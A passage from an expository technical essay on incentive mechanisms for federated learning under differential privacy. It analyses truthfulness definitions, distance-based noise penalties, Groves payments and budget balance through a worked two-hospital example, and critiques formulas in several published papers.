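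In a faithful system, no participant gains by any combination of deviations while the others behave as intended. Shneidman and Parkes use an ex-post standard, which requires no knowledge of others' private information but assumes that the others are rational and do not collude. They make proofs manageable by splitting an algorithm into phases and certifying each before the next begins. This method is hard to apply to reports of privacy sensitivity because the server cannot certify a report before training starts.

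Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, brought faithfulness to federated learning. Their clients do not report a type. The server wants each client to send its true gradient, but a client may be tempted to multiply it by a factor larger than 1, which pulls the shared model towards the client's own data. In one example, a client with 50 records trained with one that had 400. The smaller client's best factor was only slightly above 1 when the two had similar data, but when their data differed greatly, it preferred to increase the factor without limit.

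Zhang and colleagues call a mechanism (ε̃, δ̃)-faithful if, with probability at least 1 − δ̃, a client that follows the instructions when all others do has an expected cost at most ε̃ above the lowest it could achieve. The definition includes a probability because clients do not know the distribution their own data come from. The symbols ε̃ and δ̃ are different from the privacy parameters ε and δ, and Zhang and colleagues write α for privacy loss.

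When all clients count equally, their bound on ε̃ includes a term proportional to the average of 1/nₖ, where nₖ is client k's number of records. That term shrinks as clients hold more records, but not as more clients join with datasets of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also call the property "strategyproofness", a word economists normally reserve for the dominant-strategy condition. Their property doesn't meet that condition because it assumes that the other clients obey.

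### What the revelation principle allows

The revelation principle shows that the server loses nothing by insisting on honest reports, because a truthful mechanism can produce the same equilibrium outcome as any scheme in which clients misreport and the server adjusts for it.

Suppose every client in some scheme bids double its true privacy cost, so a client with a cost of 3 bids 6. The server can switch to a scheme that doubles the bids itself. The client then gets the same result by reporting 3 as it used to get by bidding 6. If it reports 4, it gets the result of a bid of 8, which it could have made before but chose not to. The server can imitate any equilibrium strategies in the same way, so any result that some equilibrium produces can also come from a scheme that asks clients for their types and makes honest reporting an equilibrium.

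Xu and colleagues use the principle this way, to limit their search to mechanisms in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. The principle does not show that any particular mechanism is truthful. It also does not strengthen the guarantee, because a mechanism that imitates a Bayesian equilibrium is guaranteed only Bayesian truthfulness.

It also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which clients lie. Hong and Duan consider three patterns of reporting in a model with two types: all clients report the same type, every client reports the opposite of its type, or all are honest. A mechanism with an honest equilibrium could also have an equilibrium in one of the dishonest patterns, and clients might settle on that one.

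The revelation principle needs a more general version when clients take hidden actions, because the server can imitate a client's bidding but cannot add the client's noise without seeing the clean update. In Myerson's version, the server recommends how much noise to add, and any equilibrium outcome can be achieved by a mechanism in which clients report their types honestly and follow the recommendation. The argument also assumes that clients lose nothing by reporting. If a client's type is itself sensitive, a full report may reveal more than an untruthful bid would.

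### Taking part and balancing the books

Truthfulness concerns what clients do after they join, while individual rationality concerns whether they want to join, which depends on when this is assessed. Let Uᵢ be client i's net gain from joining rather than staying out, and let Pᵢ be the price it pays, which is negative if it receives money.

| Stage | What is known | Individual rationality | Budget balance |
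|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Only the probabilities of the types | Average of Uᵢ over all types ≥ 0 | Average of ΣPᵢ over all types = 0 |
| Interim | One client's own type | Average of Uᵢ over the others' types ≥ 0, for each own type | Average of ΣPᵢ over the others' types = 0, for each own type |
| Ex post | Everything | Uᵢ ≥ 0 in every case | ΣPᵢ = 0 in every case |

In the fluctuating-price game, an honest sensitive hospital ends with 3 or −1, an average of 1, and an insensitive one ends with 0. Both types are therefore willing to join at the interim stage, but a sensitive hospital regrets joining when it ends with −1. If the server adds a joining fee of 0.3, an insensitive hospital expects −0.3 and stays out. The average over both types is still 0.2, so the scheme is individually rational ex ante but no longer at the interim stage. Clients generally know their own type when invited to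 join, so a voluntary scheme usually has to meet at least the interim condition.

The value of staying out also depends on the client. For a phone owner who wants only to be paid, it is about zero. A hospital that stays out can train on its own data, which gives it a worse model but avoids the privacy loss from sharing updates. Zhang and colleagues compare taking part with training alone using upper bounds on the error in each case, because clients cannot know the actual errors.

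Without the joining fee, the same game shows how a budget can balance on average without balancing every time. The server collects 8 when both hospitals are sensitive, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing otherwise, so it collects 2 on average. If it refunds 1 to each hospital, its average profit is zero, but it gains 6 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time. The refund does not depend on any report, so it leaves the incentives unchanged. Hong and Duan balance their budget in the same way, with a constant payment to each client, so their scheme needs someone who can cover the shortfalls.

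Some papers use weaker or stronger conditions than this. Zhang and colleagues require only that the server never pays out more than it takes in, and Sun and colleagues cap the server's total spending. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024), Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues design payments that sum to zero at every training step, which is the ex-post standard.

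Hong and Duan state no individual-rationality condition. They suggest that a balanced budget helps keep clients in the system long term, but individual clients can lose even when total payments balance. If the two hospitals in the earlier example moved from selfish to optimal noise with no payments, the budget would balance, but Hospital 2 would be worse off by 0.17.

### Three uses of "ex post"

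The server computes an ex-post price after clients have reported and sent their updates. Ex-post incentive compatibility means that a client would still be honest even if it knew everyone's types. Ex-post budget balance means that payments sum to zero in every case. None of these implies another. Hong and Duan combine an ex-post price with a Bayesian equilibrium analysis and a budget that balances ex ante. An auction that settles all payments before training starts has no ex-post price, but it can be ex-post incentive compatible.

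### The definitions in print

| Work | What clients must be honest about | What the others do | When honesty must be best | Sense, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Duan | Type | Report honestly | For every list of types, with all noise fixed | Ex-post, for the report alone |
| Xu and colleagues | Type | Report honestly | On average over the others' types | Bayesian |
| Sun and colleagues | Type and desired privacy budget | Anything | In every case | Dominant-strategy |
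| Zhang and colleagues | Updates | Follow the instructions | Within ε̃, with probability at least 1 − δ̃ | Approximate faithfulness |
| Chakarov and colleagues | Updates | Send true updates | Within ε, on average over the data | ε-Bayesian in name |

Xu and colleagues state the plain Bayesian condition together with interim individual rationality. Their definition does not cover obedience, which they assume in their model.

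Sun and colleagues come closest to covering both problems, since a client must be truthful about its privacy budget as well as its type. But the client declares that budget in its bid, so the requirement covers a second reported number rather than obedience. A client could declare its budget truthfully and then add more noise than its assigned budget implies.

The printed condition for the budget is also too strong, because it requires every false declaration to make the client strictly worse off. The basic auction gives every winner the same budget whatever it declared, so a false declaration changes nothing. The exact guarantees apply only to this auction, and a neural-network version meant for large markets is only approximately truthful. The basic auction meets the ex-post form of individual rationality, since its payment covers each winner's privacy cost in every case. The neural-network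 version is penalized in training for payments that fall short, but they can still occur.

Chakarov and colleagues define truthfulness as sending the gradient that the client computed. In their example, four clients with no privacy concerns want different values of a single number x, and the server minimises the average of their losses. When Client 1 triples its gradient, the result moves from x = 1.25 to about 0.94. This lowers Client 1's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises Client 3's from 3.69 to 5.39.

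Their definition averages over the data that clients draw, not over the other clients' types, so a client needs no beliefs about those types, despite the name "Bayesian". They treat privacy noise as a departure from truth, although they note that the server could allow every client the same amount. Under Hong and Duan's scheme, by contrast, a client that adds its target noise is doing what the server wants.

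Chakarov and colleagues also require a client's best strategy to be close to the truth, a condition that the other definitions leave out. An ε-Bayesian guarantee only limits how much a client can gain by departing from the truth, so the client's best strategy could still be far from it. In their main theorem, ε measures how far the best strategy may depart from the truth, and the most that a client can gain is a separate quantity, proportional to ε/N.

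That leaves Definition 2 of Hong and Duan. In the notation used here, with w̃ for the noisy updates that clients send and σ for everyone's noise levels, it requires

Cᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ, w̃; σ, α) ≤ Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α₋ᵢ, w̃; σ, α) for every α and α̂ᵢ.

This is the ex-post condition, because the inequality must hold for every list of types when the other clients report theirs truthfully. Hong and Duan, however, average each client's cost over the others' types and look for a Bayesian equilibrium. A proof using that approach could establish only the Bayesian version of the condition.

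The formula also does not average over the random noise. Read literally, it requires honesty to be best for every draw, even one that puts an honest client's update far from the rest. A price that penalises distance at a rate depending on the report cannot achieve this, because at a large enough distance the report with the lower rate always costs less. The sensible reading is that honesty must be best on average over draws.

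Even on that reading, σ is the same on both sides of the inequality, so Definition 2 compares an honest client with a liar that adds the same noise. For a tiny misreport this makes little difference, since adjusting the noise would gain the liar almost nothing extra. But Hong and Duan develop their scheme for just two types, 0.25 and 0.75 in their simulations, so any misreport is large. The prices offered to Hospital 2 above, with the bonus of 0.40, satisfy Definition 2 at the target noise, yet Hospital 2 still gains by lying.

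## How can the server charge for noise it cannot measure?

Suppose for now that the server knows every client's type, which Hong and Duan suggest it might learn from clients' behaviour in similar projects. The server can then calculate each client's target noise but cannot check whether the client used it. Hong and Duan therefore charge each client according to how far its update lies from the average of all the updates. A single distance is weak evidence of a client's noise level. But adding more noise increases the expected distance, which is all a client can go by when it chooses its noise.

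### The expected penalty

Client i pays a penalty of

pᵢ = βᵢ(w̃ᵢ − w̄)²,

where w̃ᵢ is the noisy update it sent, w̄ is the plain average of all N noisy updates, and βᵢ is a coefficient that the server sets. Each client also receives a fixed refund q, so its ex-post price is pᵢ − q.

Suppose each update is a single number and all clients would send the same number w without noise. Client i sends w + nᵢ, where nᵢ is a random draw with mean zero and variance σᵢ². The expected penalty follows in three steps.

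1. The average update is w + (n₁ + … + n_N)/N. When the server subtracts it from client i's update, w cancels, which leaves ((N−1)/N)nᵢ minus 1/N times the sum of the other clients' draws.
2. The server squares this difference. The draws are independent with mean zero, so the products of different draws average to zero and only the squares remain.
3. The expected penalty is therefore

E[pᵢ] = βᵢ[((N−1)/N)²σᵢ² + Σσⱼ²/N²], where the sum runs over the other clients j.

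The penalty rises with σᵢ², although the server never observes σᵢ. The factor ((N−1)/N)² appears because the average includes the client's own noise, which moves the average in the same direction. The factor equals 0.25 for two clients and 0.98 for a hundred. The last term charges a client for other clients' noise, which it cannot change, so it pays more but its choice is unaffected.

In this one-number version with Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of the penalty is 1.4 times its average, so an obedient client can pay several times what it expected. Real updates have many entries, so the server can add up the squared distances over all d entries and divide βᵢ by d. The average penalty then stays the same, and its standard deviation falls to √(2/d) of the average, or about 0.14% for a million entries.

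### Making each client pay for the harm

Clients add too much noise because they ignore the damage it does to the others, so the server should set βᵢ to make the expected penalty equal to that damage. For the two hospitals, each update's distance from the average is half the gap between the two updates, and the expected penalty is β(σ₁² + σ₂²)/4.

Hospital 1's noise adds 0.25σ₁² to Hospital 2's loss, because Hospital 2 puts a weight of 0.25 on error. The server therefore needs β₁/4 = 0.25, so β₁ = 1. Hospital 2's noise adds 0.75σ₂² to Hospital 1's loss, so β₂ = 3. Hospital 1 now minimises (0.75 + 0.25)σ² + 0.25/σ and chooses σ = 0.50. Hospital 2 minimises (0.25 + 0.75)σ² + 0.75/σ and chooses σ = 0.72. These are the optimal levels, and neither hospital gains by changing its own.

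The same reasoning gives a general formula, in which M is the extra model error from a small increase in client i's noise, and A is the sum of all clients' weights on error, (1 − α₁) + … + (1 − α_N).

1. Without a price, client i adds noise until (1 − αᵢ)M = αᵢcS/σᵢ², where the right side is its gain in privacy.
2. At the target noise, AM = αᵢcS/σᵢ².
3. With the penalty, client i's condition becomes (1 − αᵢ)M + 2βᵢ((N−1)/N)²σᵢ = αᵢcS/σᵢ².
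4. For the client to choose the target, the penalty term must equal (A − 1 + αᵢ)M, which is the harm to everyone else. Replacing M with its value from step 2 gives

βᵢ = N²/(2(N−1)²) · [Σ(1 − αⱼ)/A] · αᵢcS/σᵢ³,

where the sum again runs over the other clients and σᵢ is the target noise. The bracket is the share of the damage that falls on others. For Hospital 1 the three factors are 2, 0.25 and 2, which multiply to 1, and for Hospital 2 they are 2, 0.75 and 2, which multiply to 3. M has dropped out, so the formula does not depend on the exact form of the error term.

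### The published formula is slightly wrong

Hong and Duan print a different coefficient in their equation (12):

βᵢ = N² · Σ(1 − αⱼ)αⱼcS / (2(N−1)² · [(1 − α₁)σ₁³ + … + (1 − α_N)σ_N³]).

It uses the other clients' α where it should use client i's own, and a weighted sum of everyone's σ³ where it should use client i's. The two formulas agree when all clients are identical, but not in general. Equation (12) gives β = 2 for both hospitals.

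| | β₁ and β₂ | Noise of Hospital 1 | Noise of Hospital 2 | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 and 0 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 2.72 |
| Equation (12) as printed | 2 and 2 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 2.33 |
| Corrected coefficient | 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 2.31 |

The printed version charges Hospital 1 too much and Hospital 2 too little. It still achieves about 95% of the possible saving here, so the mistake matters more for Hong and Duan's claim to reach the exact optimum than for the usefulness of the idea.

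The target noise has a more serious problem. The condition that Hong and Duan use to calculate it holds at a stationary point of the social cost, not at its minimum. Under this condition, αᵢσᵢ is the same for every client, so Hospital 2, which minds privacy three times as much, would have to add a third as much noise as Hospital 1. This happens because their server weights each update by 1/σ². Halving the noise then doubles a client's privacy loss but quadruples the information in its update, so the social cost is lowest when all the information comes from the least sensitive client.

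The two hospitals can again serve as a check if we keep only the Δ term of the error bound and set all constants to 1. At Hong and Duan's target the social cost is 1.78. If Hospital 2 adds so much noise that its update contributes nothing, and Hospital 1 uses σ = 0.5, the social cost is 1.00. This is not a reason to drop Hospital 2, because the bound does not account for what the model would have learned from its patients. The penalty can still lead clients to any target the server prefers if the server fixes the weights in advance. With equal weights, as in the table, the difficulty does not arise.

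### The refund

Penalties alone would leave every client paying and the server with a surplus. To balance the budget on average, the server adds up the expected penalties and returns the total in equal parts:

q = (E[p₁] + … + E[p_N])/N.

At the optimal noise, Hospital 1 expects to pay 0.19 and Hospital 2 expects to pay 0.58. The total is 0.77, so each gets back 0.385. The refund does not depend on anything a client sends, so it does not affect the choice of noise.

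Hong and Duan's printed refund for this case is 2(N−1)²/N times the sum of βᵢσᵢ. It uses σ where it should use the variance σ², and its constant is too large. It would pay each hospital 2.66, and the server would lose about 4.6 per round, although the project's total social cost is only 2.31. Their later formula, for clients whose types are private, averages the expected penalties correctly.

An equal refund balances the budget but leaves Hospital 2 worse off, since it loses 0.17 by adding less noise at the optimum and pays 0.19 more than it gets back. Since the server knows the types here, it can instead split the 0.77 unequally. If Hospital 2 receives between 0.75 and 1.16, and Hospital 1 receives what is left or pays the shortfall, both end up no worse off than when each chose its own noise.

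### Honest clients with unusual data

The derivation assumed that all clients would send the same update if they added no noise. Hong and Duan's expected penalty has no term for differences between the clean updates, so their result depends on the same assumption. The assumption will be false for hospitals with different patients.

Suppose the two hospitals' clean updates differ by 1. Each then lies 0.5 from their average, which adds 0.25 to the expected squared distance. Hospital 1 pays 0.25 more, and Hospital 2 pays 0.75 more, which exceeds its expected penalty for noise. Neither can reduce the surcharge by adding less noise, so they still choose noise levels of 0.50 and 0.72. If the server raises both refunds by 0.50 to return the extra money, Hospital 2 is still 0.25 worse off per round for having unusual patients, and it may leave.

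Hospital 2 can also avoid most of the surcharge by altering its update. The server sends out the shared model every round, so Hospital 2 can roughly guess the average and move its clean update there. This shrinks the gap between the two clean updates from 1 to 0.5 and the surcharge from 0.75 to 0.19. The shared model loses the information that Hospital 1 could not supply, but Hospital 2 cares little about accuracy. A penalty on distance from the average therefore works best for clients with similar data, such as branches of one bank, and poorly for the varied hospitals that benefit most from pooling.

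### Sending back the old model

A client can also avoid the penalty by skipping training and returning the model that the server sent it, perhaps with a few tiny changes as a disguise. This reveals nothing about the client's records because the server already had the model.

Late in training, one round changes the model very little, so such a copy is close to what an honest client would send without noise. If Hospital 2 copies while Hospital 1 behaves honestly, Hospital 2's costs before the refund change as follows.

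| Hospital 2's cost | Honest update with σ = 0.72 | Copy of the last model |
|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Privacy loss | 1.04 | 0 |
| Expected penalty | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1.81 | 0.25 |

If both hospitals copy, the distances are zero, nobody pays a penalty, and both collect their refunds for a model that never improves. Hong and Duan's proof does not rule out this outcome, because their clients choose only a report and a noise level. The outcome would even score very well under their cost function, which counts noise as harm but not the failure to learn. In a small consortium, members who want a good model have a reason to train that the formula omits, but that reason may be too weak for a member that cares mainly about privacy.

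### Charging for length instead of distance

Chakarov and colleagues designed their payments for clients whose data differ. In each round, client i pays

C × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients),

where mᵢ is the gradient it sends, ‖mᵢ‖² is the sum of its squared entries, and C sets the size of the payments. A client that sends a longer gradient than the others pays, and one that sends a shorter gradient receives money. The payments sum to zero in every round, so the server needs no refund formula and never has to cover a shortfall.

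Noise makes a gradient longer on average. If a client adds noise with an expected squared length of b², its expected payment rises by Cb², so the server again charges for noise without measuring it. The payment does not depend on the gradient's direction, so two clients whose gradients are +1 and −1 pay nothing, although each is a distance of 1 from their average. The scheme therefore needs clients' gradients to be similar in length but not in direction. An unusual hospital may still pay, because a model that fits its patients badly tends to give it longer gradients.

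The drawback is that C has to be the same for everyone, or the payments would no longer sum to zero. With C = 0.5, the two hospitals would choose the same noise as under the printed equation (12), at a social cost of 2.33 instead of 2.31. A single rate comes close to the optimum in that example but cannot reach it exactly.

Chakarov and colleagues prove bounds on how much a client can gain by exaggerating, how much it may have to pay, and how fast the model improves. Like the possible gain, the payment bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a fixed standard of truthfulness ε. The payment bound should also contain a factor of 1/ε, because C is proportional to 1/ε, but the printed version omits it. With that factor restored, the part of the bound that comes from differences between clients grows as the standard gets stricter, so unusual clients may have to pay more.

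The bounds are also very loose for long training runs. In the proof, the squared gap between an honest and a dishonest run can double each round when the learning rate is small, and C must be large enough to cover that growth. With 100 rounds left, this multiplies C by about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. No server could charge that much, and Chakarov and colleagues used a constant C in their experiments instead.

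Those experiments give better evidence for the scheme than the bounds do. Chakarov and colleagues divided standard datasets among three clients, two honest and one that multiplied its gradient by a constant. On handwritten characters (10,650 steps) and on predicting the next letter in Shakespeare (3,550 steps), a large enough C made exaggeration unprofitable. On a Twitter sentiment task, the dishonest client had little to gain even without payments. The payments also worked when the server took the median of the updates instead of the mean, and when clients trained for several steps between updates. Only one client deviated, and it followed a fixed strategy, so the tests do not cover several clients who adapt to one another.

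Copying is an even bigger problem for this scheme than for Hong and Duan's. A client that returns the old model effectively sends a gradient of zero. When three clients all send gradients of squared length 1, nobody pays. If one of them sends zero instead, it receives C, and the two honest clients pay C/2 each. Chakarov and colleagues' theorems do not cover this case because they assume that a client can lengthen its gradient but not shorten it.

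### Paying for agreement

A buyer who cannot verify an answer can still base the payment on how well it fits the answers of others. Economists call this method peer prediction, and it is older than federated learning. In 2014 Arpita Ghosh, Katrina Ligett, Aaron Roth and Grant Schoenebeck applied it to buying yes-or-no data, such as whether someone has a certain illness, from people who care about their privacy. Hong and Duan's penalty applies the same idea to updates, using a distance instead of agreement on yes or no.

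Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, argue that rewards based on distance from the average invite clients to manipulate the result by treating similar updates as more valuable. In their method, the server scores each client in two steps, using only the sign of each entry in the client's update, which shows whether the client wants that weight to go up or down.

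1. It compares the client with another client on the same entries and records how often their signs match.
2. It subtracts how often their signs match on unrelated entries, which measures agreement by chance.

Suppose two honest clients agree on 80% of the shared entries, and each has as many positive signs as negative ones. They match on half of the unrelated entries by chance, so each scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A client that returns the old model has no real signs to report. Whether it gives the same sign everywhere or picks signs at random, it matches on half of the entries in both steps and scores zero.

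Experiments by Witt and colleagues support this. They tuned language models for general use, finance, medicine and programming, with clients training only small add-on modules. Honest clients scored between about 0.21 and 0.45, clients that sent empty or random updates scored about zero, and clients that reversed the signs of their updates scored between −0.37 and −0.46. A client that was honest on three quarters of its entries earned about half the reward of a fully honest client.

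A client that cheated by sending an update from a few rounds earlier still kept part of the reward, though older updates earned less. A client with no data could probably also earn part of the reward by sending the difference between the last two shared models, which it can calculate from what the server has already sent it.

Witt and colleagues prove that clients earn the most by being honest if most other clients are honest and each client's signs are right more often than wrong. Clients' data must also overlap. If one client has only examples of class A and another only examples of class B, their updates give no information about each other and the reward falls to zero. With five clients and very uneven data on handwritten digits, the reward for honesty was positive but only 0.039.

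Privacy noise is a much harder test, and Witt and colleagues did not include it among the attacks they tried. Suppose a clean update has length 1 and is spread over a million entries, so a typical entry is about 0.001. For ε = 0.5, the standard formula requires noise with σ of about 9.7. Each noisy entry then has the correct sign with a probability of about 0.50004, and two clients' signs would match only about three times in a billion more often than by chance. With a million entries, random variation in the score is about 0.0007, which is 200,000 times larger than that difference. The server could not tell an honest client that protects itself this strongly from one that sent random numbers. Agreement scores can therefore catch free riders where noise is light, but they cannot enforce a noise target where noise is heavy, which is where excess noise does the most damage.

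*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng et al., 2025) scores the submitted data directly. Suppose several clinics submit patients' ages. To score clinic 1, the server picks a random patient from the other clinics, say a 60-year-old. It then uses clinic 1's data to make the best possible prediction of the share of the other clinics' remaining patients who are 60 or younger. Clinic 1's loss is the squared error of that prediction. Because the server already makes the best use of clinic 1's true data, altering or inventing records can only make the prediction worse on average.

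This holds exactly if the server knows in advance how likely each possible distribution of ages is. Otherwise, it holds approximately for large datasets. Honest clinics that submit more data also get lower losses. If clinic 1 submits 100 records and the others have 400 left after the random pick, clinic 1's expected loss is at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinton and colleagues also let dishonest participants pad their data with records from image generators and language models, which raised those participants' losses.

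This method suits a data market better than a group of hospitals that refuse to share records. It requires all participants' data to come from the same distribution, so an unusual hospital would again be penalized for being unusual. It also requires the server to see the data it scores, which federated learning is meant to prevent.

### Could a client prove that it added the right noise?

The server needs peer comparison only because it cannot check the noise, and cryptography might make that check possible. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. A scheme for noise could work in three steps.

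1. The client locks in its clean update and a secret random number, using a commitment that it cannot change later and the server cannot open.
2. The server sends a random number of its own.
3. The client combines the two random numbers to generate noise at the target level, adds it to the clean update, and sends the result with a proof that it followed these steps.

Neither side can choose the noise, and the server cannot subtract it because it never learns the client's secret number. The client could still hide extra noise in the "clean" update before locking it in, so the proof should also show that the clean update's length is within a fixed limit. With a limit of 1 and a million entries, noise of σ = 9.7 per entry has a total length of about 9,700, so any extra noise that fits within the limit hardly matters.

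A client that wants more privacy than the target allows would instead cheat by committing to an empty update, or a random one within the limit, and adding exactly the required noise. Its proof would be valid even though the update was worthless. Preventing this would require the client to prove that it ran the whole training program on records it had committed to earlier. That proof takes far more computation and still does not show that the records are genuine.

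Another way to do this is with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs approved code and can certify that it did so. It could both train the model and add the noise. Witt and colleagues say that such hardware might solve the problem of dishonest reports but may be impractical for phones and other small devices. It is more realistic on a hospital server, provided that the members trust the manufacturer.

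Either technology could replace the penalty, but the server would still need to know both hospitals' types to set their targets and compensate Hospital 2 for complying.

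## Why does a false report harm the others, and what makes honesty pay?

The penalty on distance leads clients to their target noise only if the server knows every client's type. When the server has to ask, it uses each client's report to decide how much weight to give that client's update and how much to charge the other clients for their noise. A false report can therefore harm the shared model directly and also push honest clients away from the noise levels that are best for the group.

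### A noisy update with too much weight

In Hong and Duan's scheme, the server weights each update by 1/σ². It cannot see σ, so it uses σ̂, the noise that the client's reported type implies. The noise left in the combined update then has a standard deviation of

Δ = √(Σσᵢ²/σ̂ᵢ⁴) / Σ(1/σ̂ᵢ²).

Suppose two clients add noise at levels 1 and 3.

| Reports | Weights on the quiet and the noisy client | Noise left in the model |
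|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.95 |
| One client copies the other's report | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Each gives the other's report | 0.1 and 0.9 | 2.70 |

With honest reports, including the noisy client's update brings the model's noise slightly below 1, the level the quiet client's update alone would leave. With swapped reports, the noise is almost three times that level.

A client that lies uses the same model as the others, so bad weights harm it too. If all clients want the same model, the bad weights are only a side effect of a lie told for some other gain, such as a lower price. But a hospital with unusual patients might want extra weight, because it would pull the model towards its own data.

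### A wrong price for the other hospital

To see the effect on prices alone, return to the two hospitals and keep the weights equal. Assume that the server collects the reports first, then tells each hospital its target noise and its penalty rate before training. (In Hong and Duan's game the clients know only the average price, which blurs the effect but does not remove it.)

The server charges each hospital a rate per unit of σ² equal to the harm its noise does to the other, so Hospital 1's rate is one minus Hospital 2's reported type. The server refunds the part of each hospital's penalty that comes from the other hospital's noise, calculated at the other hospital's target.

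Now suppose Hospital 2, whose α is 0.75, reports 0.25, claiming to care about accuracy as much as Hospital 1 does. Hospital 1's rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so it now minimises (0.75 + 0.75)σ² + 0.25/σ, and its noise falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Hospital 2's own rate depends only on Hospital 1's report, so its best noise remains 0.72 whatever it reports.

| | Both honest | Hospital 2 reports 0.25 | Change |
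|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1's noise | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Hospital 1's cost | 1.078 | 1.105 | +0.028 |
| Hospital 2's cost | 1.233 | 1.218 | −0.015 |
| Social cost | 2.310 | 2.323 | +0.013 |

Hospital 2 gets a more accurate model because Hospital 1 loses privacy. Hospital 1 does even worse when payments are added to these costs. Its net penalty rises from 0.06 to 0.39, partly because its rate has tripled and partly because the server bases its refund on a supposed noise of 0.44 for Hospital 2, when the real noise is 0.72.

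A client is tempted to understate its privacy sensitivity when the server sets prices from reports, whereas a hospital hoping for compensation would want to exaggerate it. A server that sets prices this way and also offers compensation has to guard against both kinds of false report.

A social loss of 0.013 is about half a percent, and the loss stays moderate even if everyone lies. Suppose every client in a large group with an average α of 0.5 reported 0. Each would face about twice the right penalty rate and add 0.79 times the right noise, and the social cost would rise by about 5%. Wrong weights can do much more damage than the wrong prices in this example.

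### Making each hospital's cost equal to the total

Hospital 2 lies because it ignores what the lie costs Hospital 1. The economist Theodore Groves published the general remedy in 1973: make each person pay for the effect of their report on everyone else. *Classic Mechanism Design*, a survey chapter from a doctoral dissertation, gives the payment as

tᵢ = hᵢ(θ̂₋ᵢ) − Σ vⱼ(k*, θ̂ⱼ), where the sum runs over the other participants j.

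Here θ̂ⱼ is participant j's report, k* is the decision that maximises the total reported value, and vⱼ is the value of that decision to j. The term hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on i's report. Participant i ends up with its true value plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount it cannot influence. If it reports honestly, the organiser chooses the decision that maximises the sum of those values, so lying cannot increase its payoff.

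In federated learning, the distance penalty already charges a client for the harm that its own noise does. The Groves payment has to cover the rest of the others' costs: their reported privacy cost, plus their reported valuation of the error that their own target noise causes. For Hospital 2 this is

0.25/σ₁* + 0.75(σ₁*)²,

where σ₁* is Hospital 1's target noise. The payment is 0.688 when Hospital 2 is honest and 0.715 when it reports 0.25. The lie now costs it an extra 0.028 and still brings only 0.015 in accuracy, so it loses 0.013, exactly the amount by which the social cost rises.

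This is no coincidence. Write s for the noise that Hospital 2 actually adds, and add up everything it bears.

1. Its own cost is 0.25((σ₁*)² + s²) + 0.75/s.
2. Its penalty, after the refund, is 0.75s².
3. Its Groves payment is 0.25/σ₁* + 0.75(σ₁*)².
4. The total is (σ₁*)² + s² + 0.25/σ₁* + 0.75/s, which is the social cost.

Hospital 2 sets its noise level s directly and σ₁* through its report. The social cost is lowest at s = 0.72 and σ₁* = 0.50, and the hospital reaches both values by reporting 0.75 and using the noise level the scheme assigns. No combination of a false report and a different noise level can do better, so the scheme deters double deviations as well as false reports alone.

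The argument also works for Hong and Duan's full error bound, under which each further unit of noise variance does less harm than the one before. If the server sets the penalty rate equal to the marginal harm at the target, a client that moves away from the target pays at least as much as the harm it does, so it still cannot gain. This requires the server's targets to minimise the social cost for the reported types, but Hong and Duan's published targets do not.

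### Honest only if the other hospital is

The calculation doesn't depend on how likely each type is, so Hospital 2 would be honest even if it knew Hospital 1's type. But step 1 assumes that Hospital 1 uses its target noise, and step 3 assumes that Hospital 1's report is true. The scheme is therefore ex-post truthful, whereas Groves's original scheme is dominant-strategy truthful.

Suppose both hospitals have α = 0.75 but Hospital 1 reports 0.25. Its noise target is then 0.50, but it adds 0.91. The extra noise harms Hospital 2 through both the model and Hospital 2's own penalty, because the refund covers only the target. If Hospital 2 also reports 0.25, Hospital 1's rate triples, its noise falls to 0.72, and Hospital 2 saves 0.23 by lying.

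The same is true of Hospital 1, so if two sensitive hospitals both claim to be insensitive, neither has a reason to stop. Each adds 0.72 instead of the optimal 0.91, which raises the social cost from 2.48 to 2.60. Honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but the payments don't ensure that the hospitals reach it.

Bad equilibria are less of a worry in the standard setting, where each person's payoff depends only on the decision, a transfer and their own type. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that if the best decision is always unique and payoffs are smooth, every equilibrium of a Groves scheme that holds for all types leads to the same decision as honesty. Their result does not cover hidden noise. Bad equilibria also arise in auctions where bidders' values depend on one another's information. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent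 Valuations* shows that the generalised Groves scheme has many equilibria in such auctions, many of them inefficient, and gives conditions under which only the efficient one survives.

### The payments do not add up to zero

When both hospitals report honestly, Hospital 1 pays 1.233 and Hospital 2 pays 1.078, counting both the penalty and the Groves payment. Each pays the other's entire cost, so the server collects 2.31, the whole social cost. The server has to give this money back, or neither hospital would join.

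The mechanism cannot split the total equally, because the total depends on the reports and a hospital could lie to increase its share. Suppose that both hospitals have α = 0.25. If one claims 0.75, its half of the calculated total rises from 0.86 to 1.16, while the lie costs it only 0.02 through the Groves payment.

The server can safely refund only amounts that depend on the other hospital's report. Suppose that the two possible types are 0.25 and 0.75. The total to be returned is 1.717 if both hospitals report 0.25, 2.310 if they report different types, and 2.476 if both report 0.75. Let R₁ be Hospital 1's refund, which depends on Hospital 2's report, and R₂ the reverse. To balance every time, the server needs

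- R₁(0.25) + R₂(0.25) = 1.717
- R₁(0.75) + R₂(0.75) = 2.476
- R₁(0.25) + R₂(0.75) = 2.310
- R₁(0.75) + R₂(0.25) = 2.310

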